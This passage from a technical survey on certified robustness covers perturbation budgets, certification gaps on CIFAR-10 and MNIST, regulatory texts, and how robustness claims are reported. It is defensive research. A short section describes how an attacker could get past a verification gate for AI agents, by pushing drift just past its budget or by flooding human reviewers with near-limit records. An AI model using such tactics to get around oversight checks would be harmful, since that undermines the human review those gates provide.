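| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |
| 99% | 66 |

At a deletion rate of 99%, a 1,000-word article keeps about ten words, which may be enough to recognise it as sports news, but a 20-word message would usually be left empty. Huang and colleagues therefore let the rate depend on the length of the text. An attacker's insertions and deletions change the length and so the rate, and the researchers' proof accounts for this.

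The reported median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that corresponds to only about five more substitutions, because each one multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million or more.

The number of edits doesn't measure the change in meaning either. Inserting "not" into a film review is a single edit that can reverse the correct label, and a classifier certified against that edit would then be provably wrong. The first step of the procedure, deciding which changes don't affect the right answer, is harder for text than for tilted cameras.

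### A budget measured from software faults

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) carries out most of the procedure for software agents, which are language models that call tools, such as a credit check, and act on the results. A gate checks each result and determines whether the agent may take an action such as approving a payment. The result may carry the wrong source label or slightly outdated numbers. The paper's budget allows one wrong label together with a numerical drift of up to 0.10 in ℓ2, measured after every number is scaled to a comparable range.

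Certifying labels and numbers separately isn't enough. In one example, a record labelled "credit check" has a risk score of 0.46. The limit for approval is 0.60 for credit checks and 0.52 for sanctions screening. If only the score is off, a drift of 0.10 brings it to 0.56, which is still below the credit check limit. If only the label is wrong and the record should have been labelled "sanctions screening", the score of 0.46 is still below 0.52. If both errors occur, the score of 0.56 exceeds the limit of 0.52, and the approval is wrong. The gate therefore checks every possible label with the worst permitted drift and sends this case to a person.

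To set the budget, Delattre and colleagues injected seven kinds of fault into their test systems, with 4,000 samples of each. For the faults they meant to cover, the 95th percentile of the drift that remained after routine checks was between 0.079 and 0.095, so they declared 0.10. They then kept the certificate fixed and moved outside the budget. The table gives the share of certified approvals that were wrong:

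| Change to the record | Finance | Server monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anything within the budget | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case drift of 0.11 | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| Worst-case drift of 0.50 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Two wrong labels | 12.6% | 29.7% |
| Injected fault: outdated stored value | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Injected fault: another record's data | 32.5% | 24.4% |

In the last fault, two records share a storage key and the gate receives the wrong one. The drift then reaches about 1.2, twelve times the budget. The certificate's guarantee remained correct, but almost a third of the approvals it supported in the finance tests were wrong. Delattre and colleagues leave this fault to separate identity checks and did not measure how often any of the faults occur in real systems.

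The table shows the same pattern as the camera noise. An accidental drift of about 1.2 did much less damage than a deliberate one of 0.50, because accidental drift isn't directed toward the approval limit.

A budget measured in one system may not suit another. When the calibration was repeated on data passed through a real fraud-detection engine, the 95th percentile was 0.052, about half the declared budget. The budget's shape also affects how many safe decisions the gate approves. In a test with six numerical fields, three shapes were fitted to cover 95% of faults each. The gate approved 45% of the decisions that were safe throughout the budget when the shape was a ball, and 62% when it was an ellipsoid with a separate width for each field. With either shape, about 3.8% of approvals were wrong because of faults outside the budget.

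### Rechecking the budget during operation

In the payment data that Delattre and colleagues used, the 95th percentile of the drift passed 0.10 once a stored record was about ten seconds old. When the system accepted records up to a minute old, 1.8% of its approvals were wrong, and at 120 days the figure was 7.1%. A budget therefore needs checking for as long as the system runs.

Someone who applies an ordinary significance test after every new reading will eventually get a favourable result by luck. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) avoids this problem in a robot controller that predicts how safe its next position will be and keeps a margin for errors in the prediction. The controller starts with a large margin known to be sufficient and collects evidence that a smaller one would be enough.

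In the example, the evidence starts at 1. After each step, the controller multiplies it by 1.05 if the prediction error stayed within the smaller margin and by 0.55 if it didn't. If the margin fails 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. 62 steps without a failure raise the evidence past 20, which is enough to accept the margin, and each failure adds about twelve steps to the number needed.

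This test shows only that the margin was good enough at some point in the past. Trakas and colleagues therefore require a known limit on how fast the risk can rise as the robot moves and the disturbances change. Once the risk may have risen too far, the controller returns to the large margin until a newer test succeeds.

They simulated 200 journeys through a maze for each setting. In one setting, their best variant used 52% of the large margin on average and cut the journey from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The risk of exceeding the margin stayed within its limit in all 200 journeys. With two existing methods, which control only the long-run average, the risk exceeded the limit at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of journeys.

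However, the limit was loose, allowing a 30% chance at every step that the prediction error would exceed the margin. Such an error need not cause a collision, but under the paper's formula, the chance of ever leaving the safe region reaches 100% within five steps of when the controller could first use a smaller margin. The gain also depends on how well one can bound the rise in risk. With the most cautious bounds, the controller kept 97% of the large margin and saved no time.

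An operator could use a similar test to recheck a classifier's perturbation budget, but would need a way to measure the changes. A robot can measure its position after each move, whereas a camera receives only the altered picture, so someone would have to photograph a fixed target at regular intervals.

### What official texts ask for

Official texts generally tie robustness to the conditions of use and leave the numbers to the developer. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on proving properties of neural networks, links robustness to a "domain", the set of possible inputs given the network's operating environment. The developer must define this domain before proving that the output is stable across it, and the standard sets no general perturbation size.

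Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in themselves or their surroundings, and their developers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget or a method for choosing one. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the developer tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

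These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Developers who follow a standard that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so these drafts may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 15.

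NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary guide to attacks and defences from the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. This helps describe a threat but not choose a perturbation size. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning comes closest to the procedure above. It asks applicants to define an operational design domain, meaning the ranges of conditions in which the system will operate. Applicants must then verify that the trained model is stable across that domain and robust in adverse conditions.

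### Attackers who choose their own budget

A percentile of measured faults describes accidents, but an attacker who learns that a budget covers 95% of faults will pick a change from the other 5%. The attackers described by Gilmer and colleagues, who crop videos or knock over signs, don't follow any measured distribution. In the *CAGE* tests, exceeding the budget of 0.10 only slightly, to 0.11, made some certified approvals wrong.

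The best reply is to enforce the budget as well as measure it. A payment system can reject any record that lacks a digital signature or a recent time stamp. An attacker must then stay within the budget, where the certificate applies, or defeat the checks, so the guarantee is only as good as the checks. When the data source supplied false numbers, the gate approved none of the fabricated records that were off by 0.20, 28.3% of those off by 0.40, and all of those off by 0.80.

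A designer can also widen the budget to include what an attacker could plausibly cause. Delattre and colleagues recommend allowing for two wrong labels instead of one if someone may be causing faults on purpose. In one finance test, this lowered the share of safe decisions that the gate approved from 58.7% to 50.7%. Attackers may also try only to disrupt the review process. By sending only records close to the approval limit, they could raise the share that the gate passed to human reviewers from 41% to 99% without causing any wrong approvals.

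A limit on perturbation size is much harder to enforce for photographs. The classifier receives only the altered picture, so it can't be used to measure how much the original was changed. If an attacker puts a sticker on a sign, the designer can still bound the sticker's size, because one that covered the whole sign would no longer be a subtle attack. But an attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel, so the conditions of use set no limit until the picture shows something else.

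## Why certified accuracy falls at large budgets

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified network covers about 40% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. There are three possible reasons for losing the other 60%. The data may make robustness impossible, the altered pictures may no longer show what their labels say, or current methods may not be good enough. To see which matters most, it helps to split the loss into three gaps:

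- The data gap is the distance from 100% to the ceiling.
- The training gap is the distance from the ceiling to the best attack-tested accuracy.
- The certification gap is the distance from the best attack-tested accuracy to the best certified accuracy.

Changed labels have no gap of their own, because all these scores count the original label as the right answer.

### The gaps on CIFAR-10

The last two columns are in percentage points and assume a ceiling of 100%.

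| Budget | Ceiling, training pictures | Ceiling, photographs in general | Best under attack | Best certified | Training gap | Certification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 100% | no sound ceiling | at least 73.71% | over 70% | at most 26.3 | not known |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100% | no sound ceiling | 73.71% | 40.39% | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 100% | no sound ceiling | 84.97% | over 70% | 15.0 | under 15 |
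| ℓ2, 1.0 | 100% | no sound ceiling | at least 40% | about 40% | at most 60 | not known |
| ℓ2, 2.0 | 100% | no sound ceiling | at least 20% | about 20% | at most 80 | not known |

The 73.71% figure is for a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). That network still led the RobustBench model collection in May 2026. Its accuracy at the smaller budget of 2/255 must be at least as high.

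At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the accuracies measured under attack are too low to separate the two gaps. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports 34.54% for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Certified networks already have a higher certified accuracy than that, so the table uses their certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

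The ℓ2 certified figures may also be slightly out of date. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at perturbation sizes of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 than the methods in the survey by Li and colleagues.

The data gap is zero for the training pictures at all five budgets, so none of the loss comes from conflicts between those pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues likewise found that trained networks fell further behind the best possible classifier as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. The data gap for photographs in general is unknown.

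### Has anyone passed the 67.49% ceiling?

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Zhang and Sun saw this as consistent with their estimated ceiling of 67.49% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. By 2026, Melis and colleagues had reached 65.08%, still 2.4 points below that ceiling.

That comparison covers only deterministic certificates. For randomized smoothing, an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers the same budget. Linear interpolation between the 2019 results of Salman and colleagues at radii of 0.25 and 0.5 gives a certified accuracy of 67.7% at 0.435, so smoothing may have been close to the supposed ceiling five years before the ceiling was published.

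In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), Chen and colleagues reported certifying more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. Their certificates also hold at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, so certified accuracy at that budget has probably passed 67.49%. Some doubt remains because researchers often test such slow methods on a few hundred images, and with 500 images, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about four points.

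Attack results are also evidence against the ceiling. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues withstood attacks at 8/255 on 73.71% of test pictures. If no classifier could exceed 67.49% at 2/255, then AutoAttack would have missed a harmful change of 2/255 or smaller on at least 622 of the 10,000 test pictures, even though it could make changes of up to 8/255. AutoAttack does miss some harmful changes, but it seems unlikely to miss so many small ones.

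A confirmed result above 67.49% would show that Zhang and Sun's estimate of the ceiling is too low. The true ceiling could still be below 100%, because the classes may overlap somewhat, though less than the estimate implies.

### The same network with and without certificates

The 33-point certification gap at 8/255 is between two very different networks. The attack-tested record comes from a very large network trained on about 500 million images, most of them generated by a diffusion model, and the certified record from a specialised Lipschitz network. To isolate the accuracy lost to certification, we can compare networks of the same design.

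Melis and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in both ways. The table gives their best results for purely attack-based training, next to their certified network:

| ℓ∞ budget | Trained against attacks, under attack | Trained for certificates, certified | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 73.62% | 65.08% | 8.5 |
| 8/255 | 42.48% | 35.84% | 6.6 |
| Fall from 2/255 to 8/255 | 31.1 points | 29.2 points | |

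Certified accuracy falls by 29 points between the two budgets, and accuracy under attack falls by 31. The gap between them, which is the accuracy lost to certification, changes by only 2 points, so it can't explain the fall. On this network, whatever makes robustness harder to learn at 8/255 affects both kinds of training about equally.

Certification reduces accuracy on unaltered images more as the perturbation budget grows. The certified network's accuracy on these images was 9 points lower than the adversarially trained network's at 2/255 and 25 points lower at 8/255.

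On MNIST, the loss of robustness disappears. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network trained against attacks had 93.83% accuracy under attack, while the certified network had 93.98% certified accuracy.

The attack-trained networks may be less robust than they seem. De Palma tried to certify one with 73.26% accuracy under attack at 2/255. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per picture but proved only 1.2% of the first 500 test pictures robust. If the network's true robust accuracy is well below 73.26%, certified training loses less real robustness than the table suggests.

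### What larger networks can add

On the seven-layer network, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 42.48%, 31 points below the record of 73.71%. Most of the 33-point certification gap therefore comes from differences in network design, size and training data rather than from the certificates.

Larger networks and generated training images might improve certified accuracy. Together they have already done so for Lipschitz networks in ℓ2, but nobody has shown a comparable gain at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

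Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far size and data can take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, then fitted the loss under attack to this formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A further adjustment accounts for the quality of the generated pictures.

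The fit predicts that accuracy under attack at 8/255 levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. If the prediction is right, scaling up could in principle close about 16 points of the 26-point training gap at 8/255. Better training methods might close them with less compute.

The remaining 10 points are less certain. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve to nearly a billion times that much computation. E also applies to only one family of networks and one way of training them, so it is not a ceiling for every classifier.

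### Digits that turn into other digits

Even a perfect vision system would score lower on the standard test if an attacker could change what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to make such changes to MNIST digits, so that people would read a different digit while the network kept its old answer.

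For each test digit, the automated method searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then changed the test digit towards that match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

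| ℓ∞ budget | Automated changes that succeeded | Hand-made changes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that had certificates for 87% of test digits at a budget of 0.4. The network kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples for that budget, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples. The certificates were correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of these digits.

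Training for robustness made this problem worse. Among the digits that the automated attack had successfully changed at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks at 0.3 never gave it. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

#### Why changed labels needn't lower the score

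These results show that certified accuracy doesn't automatically fall when perturbations change the true label. The standard test counts "3" as correct even after an attacker has turned the 3 into a 5, so a network that answers "5", as a person would, is marked wrong.

A 100% ceiling can be uninformative. No two MNIST training digits conflict at a budget of 0.3, so the ceiling is 100%, yet an attacker can change what people see in at least a fifth of the digits. The ceiling doesn't account for these changes because the altered digits aren't in the dataset.

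Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can be too robust on MNIST because its digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it still works after changes of up to 0.4. It would be a poor clue for handwriting in general.

Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made robustness at large budgets harder to achieve, and the networks agreed with people more often. When the data is more varied, perturbations that change a digit's correct label can therefore reduce certified accuracy.

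### What people see in attacked photographs

Changing the label of a photograph is usually harder than changing that of a digit. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that those of 32/255 can gradually turn one class into another. Both are well above the standard budget of 8/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that labels can change at 8/255 too. They took the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong and showed them to three people and GPT-4. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid.

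In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. These pictures seemed to show an object from the wrong class. In the rest, people could no longer make out a clear object.

The 727 invalid pictures make up 7.3% of the test set. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. Changed or unreadable labels therefore account for about 7 of the 26 points in the training gap at 8/255, and the network's mistakes account for the other 19.

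The same study put average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the level at which the scaling formula predicts that networks will stop improving. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks:

- The estimate assumes that people would be right on all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which nobody checked.
- The attack targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.
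- People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than one in ten of the originals. The attack didn't cause all their errors.
- All three people belonged to the research team.

The study also doesn't measure the full share of pictures whose labels an attacker could change, because it covered only the network's errors. It left out pictures where people saw a new object but the network kept the old label, as in the MNIST experiment.

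Earlier studies suggest that how easily an attack fools people depends on the network it targets. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, work from 2018 found that attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when those people had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. As networks become more robust, attacks on them should therefore produce more invalid pictures, which will make the standard test a worse measure of further progress.

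### Training that allows for changed labels

Addepalli and colleagues tried to train networks for a CIFAR-10 budget of 16/255, where some altered pictures still look like the original and others don't. They considered changes of 8/255 imperceptible, but the attacks they examined targeted weaker networks than the one in the later human study.

Ordinary adversarial training tells the network to keep the original label on every altered picture. If an attack makes a frog look partly like a deer, the network must still answer "frog". The new method treats all pictures this way up to 12/255. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of training step:

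1. It makes a strong attack that may change what the picture shows. The network's target is a mixture of its answers to the original and to an altered version, so it may partly change its mind.
2. It makes an attack that must keep the picture looking similar to the original, according to a measure of visual similarity. The network must then keep its original answer.

Addepalli and colleagues also switched off these allowances to see how much they mattered. All the networks in this table have the same 18-layer design, and the attack is GAMA, a strong gradient-based method.

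| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Under attack, 8/255 | Under attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, trained at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% |
| Earlier method, trained at 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% |
| New method without the allowances | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| New method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

The earlier method did worse at 16/255 when trained for that budget than when trained for 8/255. Changed labels can't be the main reason, because the new method did much better even without allowing for them. Most of the gain probably came from other improvements to the training, such as raising the budget gradually.

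The allowances raised accuracy by 3.1 points on unaltered pictures and lowered it by 2.2 points under attack at 16/255. Some of that drop may be correct behaviour, because the test counts a changed answer as an error even when the attack has changed what the picture shows.

Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast pictures change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. A budget of 16/255 is therefore too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures and reasonable for others.

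### Which cause dominates at which budget

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls at 2/255 and 8/255 mainly because robust networks are hard to train. Accuracy under attack falls as steeply as certified accuracy on the same network, and the known conflicts in the data account for none of the drop. Changed labels account for about 7 points of the loss at 8/255. Nobody has measured their effect at 2/255, but it should be smaller there.

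Current certification methods add a further loss, which was 7 to 9 points on the seven-layer network and is much larger if we compare the best networks of each kind at 8/255. The same explanation probably holds for ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 to 2.0, though the attack results at 1.0 and 2.0 are too poor to show how much of the loss comes from training and how much from certification.

On CIFAR-10, training methods still matter a great deal at 16/255, but some perturbations change an image's correct label, which makes certified accuracy hard to interpret. By 25/255 to 32/255, these label changes are the main problem, and high certified accuracy would no longer be desirable. The perturbation ranges of the closest training images with different labels also begin to overlap at about 27/255. On MNIST, label changes are already a serious problem at 0.3, where certified accuracy is still about 94%.

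Two experiments could settle much of what is still uncertain. The first would measure, for each of several hundred photographs, the smallest change that makes most people see another class. The raters should be independent of the researchers, and the changes should come from several robust networks as well as from people editing by hand. The results would give an upper estimate of the share of photographs that keep their labels at each budget, whichever network is being tested. The true share could be lower because the search could miss smaller changes that also work.

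The second experiment would train certified and adversarially trained networks of the same sizes on the same generated images, at several budgets. If certified accuracy at 8/255 rose with network size and data as quickly as accuracy under attack, the large certification gap would mostly be due to a lack of scale. If certified accuracy stopped improving, the gap would be due to the certification methods.

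The data gap for photographs in general is harder to measure. Researchers could compute the ceiling for larger and larger sets of generated pictures and see whether it drops below 100% at the usual budgets. A drop would prove that the generated classes conflict, but real photographs might still be further apart.

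## Whether one budget is enough, and what a robustness claim should report

A result at one budget limits the results at others, because certified accuracy never rises with the budget. A classifier that certifies 43% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 must certify at least 43% at 0.25 and at most 43% at 1.0. These limits leave a lot of room. Cohen and colleagues built four smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with different noise levels and certified each at a range of ℓ2 radii. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent:

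| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| σ = 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Best σ for each radius | 83 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The ranking of classifiers can change with the budget. At 0.5, the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, the classifiers with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 are almost tied. But the first is 11 points more accurate on unaltered pictures, and at 1.0 the second certifies 22% while the first certifies nothing, because its certified radius is capped at 3.8σ, or 0.95. The ranking can also change well below the caps, as it does at about 1.0, where the curves for σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00 cross.

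The last row of the table combines results from different classifiers. It lists 83% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 14% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, but the classifier that achieves that 14% labels only 47% of unaltered pictures correctly. The row shows what a training method can achieve when the engineer knows the radius in advance and chooses σ to suit it, so it is useful for comparing methods but not for describing a deployed system.

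### The average certified radius

Many papers summarise the whole curve by the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, counting each misclassified picture as zero. In the earlier example of five pictures, the four correct ones had radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, so the average is 2.4/5, or 0.48. The average also equals the area under the accuracy curve. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses that area to choose one noise level for each method it compares, which avoids mixing several models in one table row.

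In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should abandon the average certified radius, even though it is convenient because it needs no choice of budget. They begin with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Noise never changes its answer, so its certified radius grows without limit as the sample count N rises. It is right on only one class, but that is enough to make its average arbitrarily high.

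The comparison is between two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always answers "cat", and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so p = 0.9 throughout. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the usual sample count.

| Sample count N | Always "cat" | p = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
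| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The lead changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average. With 100,000 copies, it certifies half of the inputs at a radius of 1.0, while the other classifier certifies all of them. At 1.5, the constant classifier still certifies half, and the other certifies none. Choosing by the average therefore gives the wrong classifier for a deployment budget of 1.0.

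The constant classifier has a lower average certified radius on problems with more classes. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies of each input, its average is only 0.38, and raising that to 1.0 without changing σ would take about 10²⁴ copies. However, raising σ to 3 with the same 100,000 copies would bring the average to 1.14, so averages are comparable only at the same noise level.

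The average radius also rises far more with improvement on easy pictures than on hard ones. At σ = 1, raising the share of a picture's noisy copies that are classified correctly from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising that share from 0 to 50% adds nothing, and a hard picture has to reach 76% to have a radius of 0.7.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them claimed the best results with customized models. Seven of those ten based the claim only on the average certified radius and did not show higher certified accuracy at every radius.

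To see whether neglecting hard pictures could produce similar gains, Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy copies at σ = 1 and then dropped every picture for which it got fewer than 40% of the copies right. This removed 42% of the training set. They also trained more often on pictures with large radii and searched for noise that would still mislead the network on easy ones. The table compares the result with ordinary training on noisy copies:

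| Training | Average radius | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Hard pictures dropped | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

The new average was the highest of the seven methods Sun and colleagues compared at that noise level. The two networks tie at a radius of 0.5. Dropping the hard pictures makes the network worse at smaller radii and much better at larger ones. The gain at 2.5 is real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii. Their evidence is therefore stronger against using the average as a summary than against the training methods that raised it.

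#### Publishing the distribution of p

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels when everyone uses the same sample count and confidence level. When these settings vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p, measured with a large sample such as 100,000 noisy copies. For every value from 50% to 100%, this distribution gives the fraction of test pictures for which at least that share of noisy copies are classified correctly.

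An engineer can use this distribution to estimate certified accuracy at another sample count without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 copies of each picture, and the allowed chance of error is 1%. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires at least 81 of the 100 votes. For the network trained without hard pictures, p is at least 81% on 31.6% of test pictures, so its certified accuracy would be about 31.6%, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 copies.

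If one network's share is at least as high as another's at every p, that network is at least as good for any sample count. Often neither network meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, the method with the highest average radius is the worst of all those tested when p is below 75%.

For a single noise level and a large sample, the distribution of p contains the same information as the accuracy curve, because each p corresponds to one radius. It can't replace the curve when noise levels differ, because the same p then corresponds to different radii. For example, a p of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.

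### Sweeping the budget with attacks

In their 2019 guide to evaluating defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve for attack-based tests too, partly to check the attack. They advise raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every picture. A success rate that drops as the budget grows is a sign of a faulty attack.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) found cases where attack success fell as the budget grew in the published evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence that depends on keeping certain values secret. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0. At 1.0, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a working attack would always succeed. A result at only one of these budgets would not have shown the drop.

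A curve needn't take much more computation than a single point. An attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error gives the whole curve in one run. For attacks with a fixed budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image, which takes about four runs per image to choose among 16 budgets.

They also want evaluators to count a picture as robust only if it survives every attack tried. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of pictures. If they succeed on the same pictures, accuracy under both attacks is 70%, but if they have no successes in common, it is 40%. Average accuracy under each attack alone is 70% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

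In their checklist, they ask researchers to justify the norm and the budget, but they don't specify a value for the budget. They also warn that a defence can satisfy every item and still be useless.

### The smallest harmful change for each input

A paper can report the budget at which each input fails, rather than how many inputs pass at each budget. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, give three objections to accuracy at a single budget. Someone has to choose the budget before the test, perhaps without knowing what is acceptable. The score doesn't measure how much each input can change before it fails. And two networks with the same score may have very different margins beyond the chosen budget.

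They measured these margins for 12 MNIST networks trained without any defence, using up to 100 training digits and 100 test digits per network. For each digit, they used a complete verifier to search 200 ℓ∞ budgets between 0.001 and 0.399 for the largest at which the network was provably right. The search ran two queries at a time and took about 12 queries and nearly two hours per training digit.

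For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the budgets follow a bell curve. If this held in general, two points would determine the whole accuracy curve. Suppose a network is robust on 50% of the digits it classifies correctly at a budget of 0.02, and on 16% at 0.04. The bell curve then predicts 2.3% at 0.08. One point would not be enough, because it can't determine both the centre and the width of the bell curve.

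An evaluator still has to measure the curve rather than rely on this shortcut. A test on about 100 digits can miss differences in the distribution's shape, especially at large budgets, where few digits remain, and most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues examined didn't follow a log-normal distribution.

Results for individual inputs also show losses that an average hides. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), adversarial training on a small network raised the average size of the smallest harmful change from 0.039 to 0.165, but that change shrank for several inputs.

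Verifiers don't always finish, so a report should give both the largest budget proved robust and the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. Otherwise readers could mistake an unfinished search for a fragile input. On the 12 MNIST networks, time-outs and other failures left a wider gap than usual between these two values in 61 of 2,301 searches. On some larger networks for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs, verification took too much computation to give precise distributions.

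### What a guarantee must state about itself

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim for attack-based tests: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the model. A certificate covers every attack within the budget, so a certified claim doesn't need to list attacks, but it has its own conditions.

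#### Which inputs, and whether the labels are right

A certified label can still be wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports the share of ImageNet images that a smoothed classifier certified and the share that it certified and labelled correctly. At a radius of 0.14, these were 70.1% and 56.1%, so one in five certified labels was wrong. At 0.75, they were 45.5% and 41.1%, so about one in ten was wrong. Users of a deployed system see the certificates but not the true labels, so they need to know this error rate.

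Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates for a test set prove nothing about other inputs. A deployed system can certify each new picture as it arrives, but an attacker may already have altered it. If the certificate's radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the original still lies within the certified region around the received picture, so both have the same label. When changes aren't symmetrical, the certificate has to cover the reverse change, such as deleting words if the attacker can insert them.

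A robustness claim should also report whether the certified radius covers the stated budget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15 for selected features of network traffic. It acknowledges that these radii don't fully cover its ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, under which a change can have an ℓ2 length of about 0.19 to 0.26.

#### Confidence, sample count and abstentions

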